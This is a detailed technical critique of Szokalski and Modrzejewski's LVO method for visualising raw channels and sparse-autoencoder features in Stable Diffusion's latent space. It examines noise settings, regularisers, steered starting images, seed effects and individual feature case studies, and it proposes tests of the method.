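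At high time-steps, though, the influence is mostly limited to coarse patterns. If the optimiser raises part of the latent by 1, the rise at t = 621 is 0.376, against noise with a standard deviation of 0.927, so the noise hides a change to a single entry. Averaging over a block of 4 × 4 entries, the area behind one position in LVO's main layer, divides that standard deviation by four, to 0.23. Averaging over 16 × 16 entries reduces it to 0.06, and the rise is then more than six times as large.

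Drawing new noise at every update therefore makes the gradient fairly consistent for coarse patterns and erratic for fine ones. This should discourage the adversarial pixel-level patterns that spoil unregularised visualisations, since a pattern that works with only one draw of noise is not reinforced by the next. For the same reason, any crisp detail in a visualisation at t = 621 probably comes more from the starting image or the decoder than from the unit.

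Adding noise also strengthens the penalties relative to the activation. By the chain rule, the activation's gradient with respect to z is √ᾱ_t times its gradient with respect to z_t, while the penalties act on z directly, so their gradients are not scaled down. At t = 621, this makes the penalties about 2.7 times as strong relative to the activation, if the unit is otherwise equally sensitive to its input. Comparing images made with and without noise therefore also compares two strengths of regularisation.

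### Images with and without noise

Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared the two settings on 12 units (six raw channels and six SAE features), chosen because their starting images looked promising. They optimised each unit at its "first" activity peak and judged the results by eye. "First" presumably means the most active peak, since raw channel 25 has peaks at 61, 301 and 421 and they tested it at 301.

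| Result | Raw channels | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer with noise | 19 (t = 161), 30 (t = 561) | 15 (t = 161) |
| Clearer without noise | 21 (t = 541), 25 (t = 301) | 27 (t = 561) |
| No clear difference | 22 (t = 321), 26 (t = 1) | 10 (t = 641), 14 (t = 1), 21 (t = 1), 23 (t = 41) |

With noise, channel 19 showed clearer hills and trees, channel 30 clearer foliage, and feature 15 clearer green diagonal strokes. Without noise, channel 25 showed a cleaner pattern of fur and noses, and feature 27 a more coherent pink and red flower pattern. In two further examples from an early convolution layer, noise improved the visualisation of one channel at t = 50 and worsened that of another at t = 200.

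Of the twelve units, three gave results in favour of noise, three gave results against it and six were draws. Four of the draws are uninformative because they come from t = 1 and t = 41, where the noise supplies at most 4% of the variance and the network receives nearly the same input either way. The remaining eight units are too few to rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. The time-step doesn't explain the split, since t = 561 appears among both the wins and the losses.

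The most surprising result was for feature 10, whose images with and without noise were nearly identical at t = 641, even though noise makes up about 88% of the variance at that time-step. This may be because the feature's visualisations consist mainly of soft reddish tones, and broad areas of colour survive heavy noise. Both runs may also have stayed close to their shared starting image.

Since neither setting was better, Szokalski and Modrzejewski kept the noise optional. They ran every later comparison with and without it and reported the better result for each feature. They do not say which setting they used for the images in their main case studies.

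Choosing the noise setting by appearance is a reasonable way to get legible pictures. But the noise is meant to put the network in the condition that the label "t = 301" refers to, and a blurry image obtained in that condition may be more faithful than a clear one obtained outside it. Choosing by appearance also makes images harder to compare. If a unit's image at t = 61 came from a run without noise and its image at t = 301 came from a run with noise, a difference between them might come from the noise setting rather than the time-step.

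### What "at t" means without noise

When no noise is added, the time-step t still shifts the network's channels, but the latent is as clean as it would be at the end of generation. The image therefore shows only which clean latent excites the unit when the channels are set for t.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski go further and say that such an image corresponds to a much later stage of denoising. That would follow if the network inferred the noise level mainly from the latent and relied little on t. *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?* (2025) gives some support to the idea that a network could do this. It reports that many denoising models still work well without being given the noise level, so the noisy data must contain enough information about it. But those models were trained without t, while Stable Diffusion received t throughout its training and probably learned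 to use it.

If the network relies on both, a clean latent labelled t = 301 gives it two contradictory signals, and the unit's response may not correspond to any stage of denoising. One could test this by visualising the same unit without noise at t = 301 and at t = 1. If those two images match and the version with noise at t = 301 looks different, the claim about a later stage is probably right. Szokalski and Modrzejewski report no such comparison.

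Research on extracting features for other vision tasks suggests how much activations depend on the noise and the time-step. The usual procedure is to add noise to a real image, run the network once at a chosen time-step, and record the activations, which is the forward half of LVO's loop. *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion* (2023) uses these activations to match corresponding points in different pictures, and by default averages them over eight draws of noise. In *CleanDIFT* (2024), Stracke, Baumann and colleagues compared the activations for a noisy image with those for the noise alone at t = 999, and found that the noise alone accounted for a substantial part of the variance even at t = 261. They then tried to explain the rest with the activations for the clean image at t = 0, but at intermediate time-steps a substantial part remained unexplained.

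So activations in the middle of the range are more than a weaker version of the activations for a clean image, and leaving out the noise may well change what a unit responds to. But Stracke and colleagues changed the time-step and the amount of noise together, so their result doesn't show what happens when t stays at 301 and only the noise is removed, which is the case that matters for LVO. They did obtain useful activations from clean images, but only by fine-tuning a copy of the network for that purpose.

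A more direct test would be to take a latent that LVO optimised without noise, add the proper amount of noise for its time-step in, say, 20 different draws, and record the unit's activation each time. If the activation stays high, omitting the noise did little harm. If it collapses, the latent excited the unit only because it was cleaner than anything the network normally receives at that time-step, so the image is poor evidence of the unit's role in generation. The test takes 20 forward passes and doesn't require judging images by eye.

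### The missing prompt and pooling rule

Szokalski and Modrzejewski list the learning rate, number of updates, penalties and transformation strength, but omit two settings that could change the images. One is the text condition c during optimisation, which acts on the unit's own layer as well as on earlier ones.

The obvious choice of prompt is an empty one, as in Cywiński and Deja's steering experiments. Whatever excites the unit must then come from the latent (or from t), which makes the image easier to interpret. But the activity profile comes from pictures with prompts, such as "An Cats image in Pointillism style", and a unit that often fires at t = 301 with such a prompt may have a different peak without one. If a unit responds mainly to a word, the optimiser might need an unusual latent to make up for the missing text.

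The other option is to use a prompt from the unit's dataset examples. This would keep the loop close to the conditions in which the unit was active, but would make it harder to attribute the result to the latent. If the prompt mentions flowers and the image contains roses, the text may have contributed by raising the unit's response to anything rose-like. Running the loop with an empty prompt, a matching prompt and an unrelated one would show how much the choice matters.

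The other missing setting is the pooling rule, which reduces the unit's 256 activations to the single number that Adam increases. An implementer could use the average, the maximum or the value at one position. Using the average tends to fill the picture with copies of a pattern, as in Olah and colleagues' channel visualisations. The maximum depends only on the position with the highest activation, so the starting image and the penalties determine the rest of the picture.

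The activity profile needs a pooling rule as well. For example, across 256 positions, a feature for eyes might have an activation of 3 at four positions and a feature for sky might have 0.5 at 100, with both at zero elsewhere. The eye feature would have the higher maximum (3 against 0.5), but the sky feature would have the higher average (0.195 against 0.047). The choice of rule can therefore affect which units enter the top 20, where their peaks lie, and at which time-steps LVO visualises them. It also affects what a published activation means, since an average of 10 would indicate a strong response across the whole picture, while a maximum of 10 could come from a single spot.

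Optimising an SAE feature also requires choosing whether to maximise its value before or after the TopK rule applies. Wherever TopK sets a feature's activation to zero, its gradient is also zero, so the optimiser cannot increase a feature that is inactive everywhere. Maximising the value after TopK therefore works only if the starting image already excites the feature somewhere, which steering should help with. The encoder's output before TopK has a gradient everywhere, but increasing it does not guarantee that the feature becomes active, because other features may grow faster. Szokalski and Modrzejewski do not specify which of the two they optimised.

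They released their code on GitHub and say its configuration files document every hyperparameter, so an implementer can look there for these choices. Someone working from the published description alone could match every listed setting and still get different pictures.

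## Starting images, regularisers and how the optimisation breaks down

Szokalski and Modrzejewski found most of LVO's settings by trial and error. They started from a minimal version of the method, varied one group of settings at a time, and changed the default only when another value produced visibly better pictures. They began with the first 30 raw channels and the first 30 SAE features of their main layer, then made most comparisons on the six channels and six features with the most promising starting images.

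These trials show that a visualisation can fail when the latent fills with noise, drifts to values that the decoder renders badly, or deteriorates because the run lasts too long. The penalties that prevent these failures can also erase the pattern that excites the unit.

### High-frequency noise

When Szokalski and Modrzejewski started from random noise, the optimisation for all 12 calibration units collapsed into the high-frequency noise also seen when visualising classifiers. The decoded images for both raw channels and SAE features showed dense fragments with no recognisable content.

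Random starts work in image classifiers. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al.) uses Adam with the same learning rate as LVO, 0.05, but for 2,560 updates instead of 100. *SALVE* (2025) visualises a classifier's SAE features from random noise, so SAE features don't always need a special starting image. It penalises large pixel values and total variation, and transforms the image at random at each step.

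LVO may have failed from a random start partly because Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared random and steered starts before they had tried spectral filtering or tuned the penalties. They don't report repeating the comparison with the final settings, so the steered start, though clearly necessary for the minimal version of LVO, may not be necessary for the finished one. Some of the noise may also be left over from the starting latent. If that latent had a variance of 1, like an ordinary latent, 100 updates would remove its noise only where the gradient pushed consistently. Starting from a blank latent would show how much noise the optimiser adds.

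Early convolution layers were much easier to visualise. A naive version of LVO, without an SAE or the full set of regularisers, produced clear geometric and colour patterns there, similar to those in the first layers of Inception V1. Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute this to the gradient's shorter path. One early layer they tested, down_blocks.1.resnets.1.conv1, comes after one strided convolution, while the main layer comes after three. This fits their explanation, but early units also respond to simpler features, such as stripes or patches of colour, which an observer can recognise even in a fairly noisy picture.

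For the main layer, spectral filtering is used to reduce noise in the gradient. At each update, the program splits the gradient into waves, divides each wave's amplitude by its frequency, and recombines the waves. A latent 64 entries wide can hold horizontal waves of 1 to 32 cycles, so the finest becomes 32 times weaker relative to the coarsest. Filtering improved the images for seven of the 12 units, made no clear difference for four, and washed out the colours for channel 21.

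Olah and colleagues also slowed down the fine waves, but they had Adam adjust the strengths of the waves directly, which cancelled much of the slowing. In LVO, Adam adjusts the entries of the latent after the filter has acted, so it should cancel less of the slowing.

Random transformations also helped. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tried three levels:

| Level | Largest shift | Largest rotation | Scale setting |
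|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 latent entry | 5° | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8 latent entries | 15° | 1.2 |
| 3 | 16 latent entries | 45° | 1.8 |

Each latent entry covers 8 pixels, so level 1 can shift the picture by 8 pixels and level 3 by a quarter of its width. Without transformations, the images for raw channels had dense, repeating artefacts. Level 1 reduced these, but higher levels usually removed the structure too. Channel 19, for example, showed hills and trees at level 1 but only abstract colour at level 3. No single level worked best across SAE features, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose level 1 for both raw channels and SAE features.

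### The steered starting image

LVO makes its starting images by steering the unit. The strength at time-step t is

λ_{i,t} = γ · max f_{i,t}(x)

where the maximum is the unit's highest activation at that time-step over the training data, and γ is a multiplier that the researcher chooses. For a raw channel, the program adds λ to that one channel.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski settled on γ = 50 for raw channels and γ = 500 for SAE features. The formula therefore gives an SAE feature with a maximum of 4 a push of 2,000 at every position, so a starting image shows the effect of a signal far stronger than any the model normally produces.

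The starting image was meant to have a recognisable structure while leaving the optimiser room to change it. For raw channels, weak steering changed little. A house-like shape appeared for channel 5 at γ = 10, but the same seed produced it for unrelated channels too. At γ = 1,000, the pictures turned into noise or flat colour. Values of 50 and 100 both gave leaves, textures and crowds. Of the 12 channels compared, six looked best at 50 and five at 100, while channel 5 looked equally good at 10 and 50.

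The SAE features varied even more. Of eight features, three looked best with a multiplier of 100, three with 500 and one with 1,000, while one was tied between 500 and 1,000. Szokalski and Modrzejewski link the larger multiplier to the sparsity of SAE activations. That explanation is incomplete, because λ already scales with the unit's maximum activation, which can be high even for a feature that rarely fires. The pooling rule might explain the rest. If they averaged activations over all positions, a feature active in only a few places would have a low recorded maximum and need a larger multiplier.

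LVO steers only at time-steps where the unit has nonzero activity, meaning it entered the top 20 for at least one picture. This gave small but consistent improvements over steering at every time-step. Channel 22 was less washed out, channel 19 produced a recognisable bird, and feature 27 no longer collapsed into flat colour. It made no difference to channels 25 and 26, which were active over the whole range.

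Starting from a steered image makes the final image harder to interpret, because the steered image already shows the unit's effects. Strong steering of feature 27 produced a clear picture of flowers, and its optimised images also showed flowers. The flowers may have remained because they excite the feature, or because nothing removed them. This is less of a concern for channel 19, where steering produced a bird and optimisation produced trees and hills.

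Work on classifiers suggests that the starting image influences the result without fully determining it. In their study of multifaceted units, Nguyen and colleagues usually got an image of the same general type as the starting image, with different details. But when they optimised for "ostrich" from an average of pictures that mostly showed wild dogs, cows and giraffes, they got ostriches. Some hidden units produced nearly the same image from completely different starting images.

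The same test would work for LVO. One could start optimising feature 27 from an image made by steering a different feature, and see whether flowers still appear. Szokalski and Modrzejewski use five starting images per unit, but all five come from steering that same unit, so they may share whatever the steering adds.

### Values outside the decoder's usual range

LVO also has to prevent the glaring colours that extreme latent values produce. Rombach and colleagues rescale latents to a standard deviation of 1, and LVO treats −3 to 3 as the normal range. This range is a rule of thumb. Even if the entries followed a normal distribution exactly, about 44 of the 16,384 would fall outside it, and the real distribution may differ because the term that pulls latents towards a normal distribution during the autoencoder's training has a weight of only about one in a million.

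Szokalski and Modrzejewski introduce two penalties:

R_range(z) = mean(ReLU(|z| − 3)²)

R_moment(z) = |mean(z)| + |√var(z) − 1|

The range penalty affects only entries beyond ±3 and grows with the square of the excess. The moment penalty pulls the mean of the whole latent towards 0 and its standard deviation towards 1.

In an invented latent with four entries, z = (6, 0, 0, −2), only the 6 lies outside the range, by 3, so the range penalty is (9 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2.25. The mean is 1. The squared deviations from it are 25, 1, 1 and 9, which average 9, so the standard deviation is 3. The moment penalty is |1| + |3 − 1| = 3. With a weight of 0.5 on each, the two penalties subtract 1.125 + 1.5 = 2.625 from the objective.

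The penalties detect different problems. For z = (3, 3, 3, 3), the range penalty is zero, but the moment penalty is 3 + 1 = 4, because the mean is 3 instead of 0 and the standard deviation is 0 instead of 1. The moment penalty can also discourage legitimate pictures, such as plain or very dark ones, whose latents may not have that mean and standard deviation.

A range penalty with a weight of 0.5 reduced glaring colours in raw channels 21, 22 and 30, but channel 25 looked better without it. Raising the weight to 1 and then 5 made the raw channels' colours progressively greyer. The moment penalty had no consistent effect on raw channels but helped four of the six SAE features. Earlier work had used similar penalties on pixels, which Nguyen and colleagues found suppressed extreme values without making the overall colours realistic. They found that starting from an average of real images did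 more to make the colours realistic. LVO's steered start may likewise contribute to its natural colours.

### Runs that last too long

To find the right length of run, Szokalski and Modrzejewski tried four learning rates and four numbers of updates on raw channels 19 and 25 and SAE features 15 and 27. Multiplying the two numbers gives a rough limit on how far Adam can move an entry:

| Learning rate | Updates | Approximate limit on movement | Result |
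|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100–200 | 0.1–0.2 | not yet converged |
| 0.05 | 100 | 5 | clear images for all four units |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | clear hills and trees for channel 19 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | coherent structure for channel 19 |
| 0.05–0.1 | 1,000–2,000 | 50–200 | visible high-frequency artefacts |

The good images all have a limit of 5 to 10, and artefacts appear at 50 and above, so the distance from the starting image may matter more than the number of updates.

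The formula defines an LVO visualisation as the latent with the highest objective value, but the artefacts suggest that the optimiser was still finding higher values in noisy latents. If so, stopping after 100 updates acts as another regulariser, and the published image is an intermediate step between the starting image and a noisy maximum.

Olah and colleagues ran their optimisation about 25 times as long and still got legible pictures, so stronger regularisation might make early stopping unnecessary. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tested run length before tuning the transformations and penalties, and they report no long runs with the final settings.

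### Smoothing that removes the pattern

To counter noise, LVO also uses two techniques familiar from work on classifiers. It applies a total variation penalty to the latent and a decaying blur to the gradient.

Small amounts of total variation regularisation and gradient blur both helped raw channels. A total variation weight of 0.5 reduced noise and fragmentation in most channels, though it erased the fine feather-like texture of channel 26. A gradient blur with a width of 0.5 latent entries gave clearer shapes and more contrast. Larger values of either setting smoothed the images too much.

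Even the smallest amount of regularisation made the images worse for most SAE features. Total variation began to wash out structure at a weight of 0.5, and weights of 1 and 5 left nearly uniform images. It improved only feature 23. Gradient blur improved none of the six features and degraded four.

The difference might be one of scale. If the SAE feature's activation changes less in response to the latent than the raw channel's does, the same penalty weight affects the result more. But scale can't explain the harm from gradient blur, which smooths a gradient of any size by the same proportion. Perhaps these SAE features respond to finer structure, such as thin strokes and cables.

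Smoothing may also work less well on latents than on pixels. *Improving the Diffusability of Autoencoders* (2025) reports that suppressing high frequencies in latents during training brings their spectrum closer to that of ordinary images. This implies that unmodified latents contain relatively more fine variation than images. Some of the differences between neighbouring values that total variation penalises may therefore be part of a normal latent, and the decoder may depend on them to produce sharp detail.

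### Final settings

The next table counts the responses of the six calibration units of each kind to each regulariser. "Unclear" covers ties and units whose response depended on whether the run included schedule-matched noise.

| Regulariser | Raw channels: better with / better without / unclear | SAE features: better with / better without / unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral filtering | 4 / 1 / 1 | 3 / 0 / 3 |
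| Random transformations | 5 / 0 / 1 | 2 / 0 / 4 |
| Total variation | 4 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 4 / 1 |
| Gradient blur | 4 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 4 / 2 |
| Range penalty | 3 / 1 / 2 | 3 / 0 / 3 |
| Moment penalty | 0 / 0 / 6 | 4 / 2 / 0 |

From these comparisons, Szokalski and Modrzejewski arrived at the following settings:

| Setting | Raw channels | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Steering multiplier γ | 50 | 500 |
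| Time-steps for steering | active only | active only |
| Schedule-matched noise | chosen per unit | chosen per unit |
| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Updates | 100 | 100 |
| Spectral filtering | on | on |
| Jitter / rotation / scale | 1 / 5° / 1.1 | 1 / 5° / 1.1 |
| Total variation weight | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient blur | 0.5 | 0 |
| Range penalty weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moment penalty weight | 0 | 0.5 |

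The clearest difference is in smoothing, where the two kinds of unit mostly worked best with opposite settings. The other differences are tentative because the comparison used six units of each kind and no blind ratings. Tuning one setting at a time can also miss combinations that work well. For example, SAE features might work with some total variation if the moment penalty were weaker.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski describe raw channels as a controlled baseline, so that any difference in interpretability comes from the SAE. The final settings weaken that claim, because the SAE and raw-channel versions also differ in steering strength, smoothing and the moment penalty. Comparing each version at its best is reasonable, but if raw channels look blurrier, the smoothing may be partly responsible.

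### The case of SAE feature 14

Feature 14 changed more than any other unit during calibration. With weak regularisation, it produced a muddy texture that looked vaguely like a crowd. Strong random transformations turned this into a clear, cable-like structure, both with and without schedule-matched noise. A moment penalty of 0.5 did the same, and so did a range penalty of 0.5, although only without noise. Szokalski and Modrzejewski saw similar structures in the feature's dataset examples. They suggest the regularisers helped the optimiser escape an uninterpretable local maximum.

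This is plausible because three regularisers that work in different ways led to the same structure, and none of them contains any information about cables. It also has a precedent in classifiers, where Nguyen and colleagues credit blurring with helping the optimiser find better local maxima with more global structure.

However, the result seems to depend on very small changes. In the earlier noise comparison, Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimised feature 14 at t = 1, where noise makes up only about 0.2% of the input's variance. If they used the same time-step in the later tests, noise this small determined whether the range penalty produced cables or mud. Both outcomes must then be easy to reach from the same start, and only repeated runs would show which is more common.

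Szokalski and Modrzejewski also say that strong transformations can expose "alternative facets" of a feature. The muddy texture may be one of these facets, in which case the feature responds to crowd-like textures as well as cables, and "cables" describes only part of what it does. If it is instead a poor local maximum, it can safely be ignored. Measuring the feature's activation on both final latents, without the penalties, would help decide between these explanations, but the paper does not report this measurement. A much higher activation for the cables would support the local maximum explanation.

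Researchers may also select the image that matches their expectations. *Feature Visualization*, an essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems (not the article of the same name by Olah and colleagues), points out that researchers adjust their procedures until the images make sense to people. It compares this to exploratory data analysis, which can suggest a hypothesis but can't confirm it. It adds that nobody has conclusively shown that networks ignore high-frequency patterns in natural images, so removing these patterns may hide part of what a unit does.

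For feature 14, there were images from 40 combinations of settings to choose from, because transformations, total variation, the range penalty, the moment penalty and gradient blur were each tested at four levels, with and without noise. The cables were preferred partly because they agreed with the dataset examples, so that agreement is weak evidence that the interpretation is right.

The examples are also open to interpretation. Szokalski and Modrzejewski's listed prompt for the "cables" feature asks for a butterfly in a Pointillist style, so any cables in that picture are shapes an observer picked out. The cables were diagonal, and features 15 and 9984 also produced diagonal strokes. All three features may respond to diagonals, but LVO might also tend to create them. Running it on random directions in the layer would show how often diagonals appear regardless of the feature.

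The risk is smaller for features outside the calibration set, such as 9984, because Szokalski and Modrzejewski had fixed every setting except the noise before visualising them. A fairer test of feature 14 would use new pictures. A researcher could write down "cables" as the prediction, then generate pictures of cables, crowds and unrelated subjects, and check which activate the feature most.

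## Results for individual features, compared across seeds and time-steps

With the settings fixed, Szokalski and Modrzejewski examined four units of the main layer in detail: raw channels 25 and 1214, and SAE features 9984 and 10331. For each unit, they compared the optimised images with each other, with the unit's dataset examples and with its steered images. These comparisons provide much of the evidence for LVO. In a checklist at the end of the paper, they explain that they report consistency across seeds and activity peaks instead of error bars because the evaluation is qualitative.

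### A grid for each unit

The optimised images for one unit form a grid with a row for each activity peak (up to three) and a column for each of the five seeds. Images in the same row share a time-step, and images in the same column share a starting image. LVO makes one starting image per seed, rather than one per peak, because it steers over all the unit's active time-steps.

If the images in a row are similar, the pattern probably doesn't depend on a particular starting image. If they differ, the unit may have several facets, or the optimiser may have stopped at different local maxima. Similar images down a column suggest that the unit responds to the same thing at different stages of denoising. Images in a column share a starting image, so any differences between them must come from the time-step or from random draws during the run.

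The dataset examples come from a narrow range of images. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built *UnlearnCanvas* by collecting 20 photographs for each of 20 kinds of object and using a commercial service to redo every photograph in 60 artistic styles. The restyling preserves the content, so the same 400 compositions recur in every style, and a model fine-tuned on these images may reproduce those compositions. Several of a unit's dataset examples could then look alike because they derive from the same photograph, which would make the unit seem more uniform than it is.

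### Channels 25 and 1214

Channel 25 has activity peaks at t = 61, 301 and 421. Across these peaks, its images mix animal eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. Its dataset examples all show animals, but of different species (dogs, cats and bears).

Szokalski and Modrzejewski treat the channel as polysemantic, but apart from the feathers, the optimised images would also fit a detector of furry animals. The feathers may appear because the channel also responds to birds, although none were among its top examples, or because the optimiser turned fur into something that looks like feathers. Recording the channel's activation on pictures of birds would help distinguish these explanations.

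Many of the dictionary features that Cywiński and Deja selected for dogs stood for a single part, such as ears or paws. Several such feature directions may overlap with raw channel 25, so maximising that channel could produce a mixture of parts.

Channel 1214 has peaks at t = 1, 181 and 401. At t = 1, its images show butterfly-like shapes on unrelated backgrounds. At the other two peaks, the images degenerate into noise that differs from seed to seed. The channel may respond to butterflies only when the picture is nearly finished, or LVO may work badly for this channel at higher time-steps, and the images alone aren't enough to tell which.

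Steering did not help with either channel. The steered images for channel 1214 had a generic focal point, and those for channel 25 had no recognisable structure.

### Features 9984 and 10331

The images for feature 9984 show delicate coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. Szokalski and Modrzejewski report this pattern at every activity peak and across seeds, but they print only a selection of images and don't say how many in the full grid show it. The researchers call the results strong evidence that the feature responds to diagonal composition, because the dataset examples share the same diagonal but are otherwise unrelated.

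Mirror images could test this interpretation directly, without LVO. Flipping a dataset example from left to right keeps its objects, colours and textures but reverses the diagonal. If the feature responds to the diagonal, its activation should fall when the network receives the flipped image at the same time-step. If the activation hardly changes, the examples probably share something else.

Feature 10331 produced human figures at two of its three peaks, and its dataset examples also contain human figures, in various artistic styles. The noise column in this table assumes that LVO added schedule-matched noise, which the paper does not state for this feature:

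| Time-step | Noise as a share of the variance | Activation | Optimised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 621 | 86% | 6.7 | human figures |
| 381 | 54% | 3.4 | human figures |
| 121 | 13% | 1.8 | plain, similar to the starting image |

The feature may matter mainly while the model is working out the picture's layout, which is mostly settled by t = 121. A human figure is a large shape, so its outline can survive a lot of noise. Cywiński and Deja noted that the features in their dictionaries tend to be active either mostly early in denoising or in the middle and later steps, and that the early ones still needed detailed interpretation. A clear image at t = 621 suggests that LVO might help interpret some of these early features.

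The optimiser may instead have failed at t = 121. A researcher could test this by taking a latent that shows a figure at t = 381, adding the level of noise used at t = 121, and running the network once with that time-step. An activation well above 1.8 would mean that the feature still responds to figures and the optimiser failed to find them, while one near zero would suggest that the feature's role had changed.

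The same exchange would work for any unit with more than one peak. Running the network on each of the unit's latents at each peak would show whether an input that excites the unit at one time-step also excites it at another. At present, this is judged by whether two images look alike, but similar images can differ in ways that affect the network's response.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski list four further features more briefly:

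| Feature | Interpretation | Prompt for the dataset example |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | cables | butterfly, Pointillism style |
| 10204 | roses | flowers, Winter style |
| 10272 | inward perspective | towers, Surrealism style |
| 10538 | waterfall foam | waterfalls, French style |

These features are reported without activations or time-steps, so a reader can't compare them with the four main units. The interpretations also differ in how much they add to the prompt. The word "towers" doesn't imply an inward perspective. Most pictures of waterfalls include foam, so that example can't show whether the feature responds to foam, to falling water or to waterfalls as a whole. The feature for roses might also respond to other flowers.

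### What the activations can show

If a high activation meant that an image was a good explanation, the clear images should have higher activations than the unclear ones, relative to what is normal for each unit. They don't:

| Unit | Highest activation reached | Normal activation | Multiple | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 25 | 14.3 | 3–5 | 2.9–4.8 | mixed animal parts |
| Channel 1214 | 11.7 | 2.5–3.5 | 3.3–4.7 | butterfly-like shapes or noise |
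| Feature 9984 | 10.6, at t = 301 | 3–4 | 2.7–3.5 | diagonal strokes |
| Feature 10331 | 6.7, at t = 621 | not stated | unknown | human figures |

At its other peaks, feature 9984 reached 7 to 8, or about 1.8 to 2.7 times its normal level, and its images were still legible. The figures in the "normal" column may not be exactly comparable, because Szokalski and Modrzejewski give a normal operating range for the channels but the highest activation observed in normal operation for feature 9984. Even with some allowance for this, the two channels exceeded their normal levels by at least as much as the feature did.

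They conclude that the optimiser did excite the channels, by finding adversarial maxima of polysemantic directions. That is plausible for the noise from channel 1214. But feature 9984 also went far beyond its normal range, and its latents could be adversarial too, even though they look orderly when decoded. Geirhos and colleagues manipulated visualisations of classifiers by adding units that only become active above the range that natural images produce. To confirm that an image shows what a feature normally responds to, a researcher would need evidence from inputs within the normal range, such as the flipped dataset examples.

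A low activation can help to rule out an image as a feature's preferred input, although a high activation can't confirm one. For feature 10331 at t = 121, the activation is 1.8 and the image is close to the starting picture. Both suggest that the optimisation achieved little, so the image shouldn't be interpreted as the feature's preferred input.

Feature 10331 also shows that a feature's activity is a poor guide to how strongly the optimiser can excite it. Its highest activation, 6.7, came from the least active of its three peaks. A feature may rarely enter the top 20 at a given time-step because few pictures contain what it responds to, but still respond very strongly when an optimiser supplies that content.

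This matters for the choice of time-steps, because LVO keeps only the three most active peaks. If feature 10331 had another peak with higher activity than the one at t = 621, LVO would have dropped t = 621 and missed the strongest response. Adding a few evenly spaced time-steps to the peaks would reduce this risk, but each would take about five minutes for the five seeds.

The typical size of the layer's activations may change during denoising, so an activation of 6.7 at t = 621 is not necessarily stronger, in relative terms, than one of 3.4 at t = 381. Dividing each value by the feature's normal maximum at the same time-step would make them easier to compare.

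### Patterns that come from the seed

The house-like shape in a weakly steered image for channel 5 also appeared for unrelated channels with the same seed, so it must have come from the seed's noise. Without that comparison, the shape would have suggested that channel 5 had something to do with houses.

Such artefacts are to be expected, because the starting noise strongly influences the finished picture. For *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), researchers generated about 46 million pictures by using 1,024 seeds with each of 22,512 prompts in both Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo. They trained a classifier to identify the seed behind a picture. On new pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, it was right 99.99% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

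Some differences between seeds were easy to see. Whatever the prompt, certain seeds tended to produce greyscale pictures or borders in Stable Diffusion 2.0, and others tended to produce large areas of white sky in SDXL Turbo. The position, size and depth of an object also depended largely on the seed. Changing the seed partway through a run had no visible effect, so the seed seems to act through the initial noise. This may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the sampler, DDIM, adds no noise after the start with its usual settings.

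*All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) reports a similar effect on layout in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The prompts asked for four objects of one kind against various backgrounds, and each seed had its own areas where objects tended to appear. One seed produced 14 correct pictures out of 16, while another produced three. According to *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), a lion and a cat generated from the same seed often share broad visual or spatial traits. The researchers therefore used the same seed for both prompts in each pair, so that differences between seeds would not obscure the comparison. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) describes the influence of initial noise on content as established.

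Researchers using LVO therefore need to compare different units within one seed, as well as one unit across seeds:

| Where the pattern appears | Likely source |
|---|---|
| many units, one seed | the seed's starting noise |
| one unit, all seeds | the unit, through steering or optimisation |
| many units, all seeds | the model, the decoder or the method |
| one unit, one seed | chance, or one facet of the unit |

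Comparing channel 5's images across seeds would be enough to show that the house is specific to one seed, since it would be missing from the other four columns of the grid. A pattern that LVO produces for every unit would appear in all five columns, so recognising it requires a comparison with other units.

LVO uses the same five seeds for each unit, so the results for different features can be compared. Starting from the same five arrays of noise, the optimisation produced diagonal strokes for feature 9984 and human figures for feature 10331. Neither the seeds nor a general tendency of the method to draw diagonals can explain this difference, so it must come from the features. They could have caused it either when they steered the starting images or during the optimisation.

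### Starting images steered by the same feature

In LVO, the five runs share steering as well as the unit they maximise, so agreement across seeds is weaker evidence than if they shared only the unit. If steering adds a similar pattern to all five starting images and the optimiser preserves it, the results will agree even if the pattern isn't what excites the feature. The grid would then show what the feature causes, which steering alone could have shown.

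Strong steering may also make the starting images more alike. Szokalski and Modrzejewski describe the steered images for feature 10331 as mostly uniform and grey-blue. Five nearly identical starting images provide little more evidence than one. The three images in each column also share a starting image, so they aren't independent. A grid of 15 matching images is therefore much weaker evidence than 15 independent matches would be.

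The paper's argument for steered starts adds to this worry. Szokalski and Modrzejewski say the optimisation tends to settle in the nearest interpretable maximum, and cite the study of multifaceted units by Nguyen and colleagues. If that is right, the result depends largely on the starting image.

Nguyen and colleagues blended pairs of training photographs in different proportions and started an optimisation from each blend. For ostriches, the result was usually either large heads against a blue sky or distant birds on grass, and rarely a mixture, so the starting image often determined which facet appeared. But when they started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper, they got a whole pepper.

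The starting image may matter most when a unit has several facets that are about equally easy to reach, and it should matter less for a monosemantic feature. But LVO's grids are supposed to show that a feature is monosemantic, so it would be circular to assume this when arguing that the starting image matters less.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski have a good reply for feature 9984. Its steered images have no consistent diagonal and look like generic pictures generated without a prompt. If the optimisation started from these images, the diagonal must have emerged later. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they describe the same images as a uniform grey-beige pattern of strokes, so the strokes may come from steering and their direction from the optimisation. The reply still answers most of the objection, because the interpretation depends on the direction. The starting images could contain a diagonal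 too faint to see, but measuring how much of their variation runs in each direction would reveal it.

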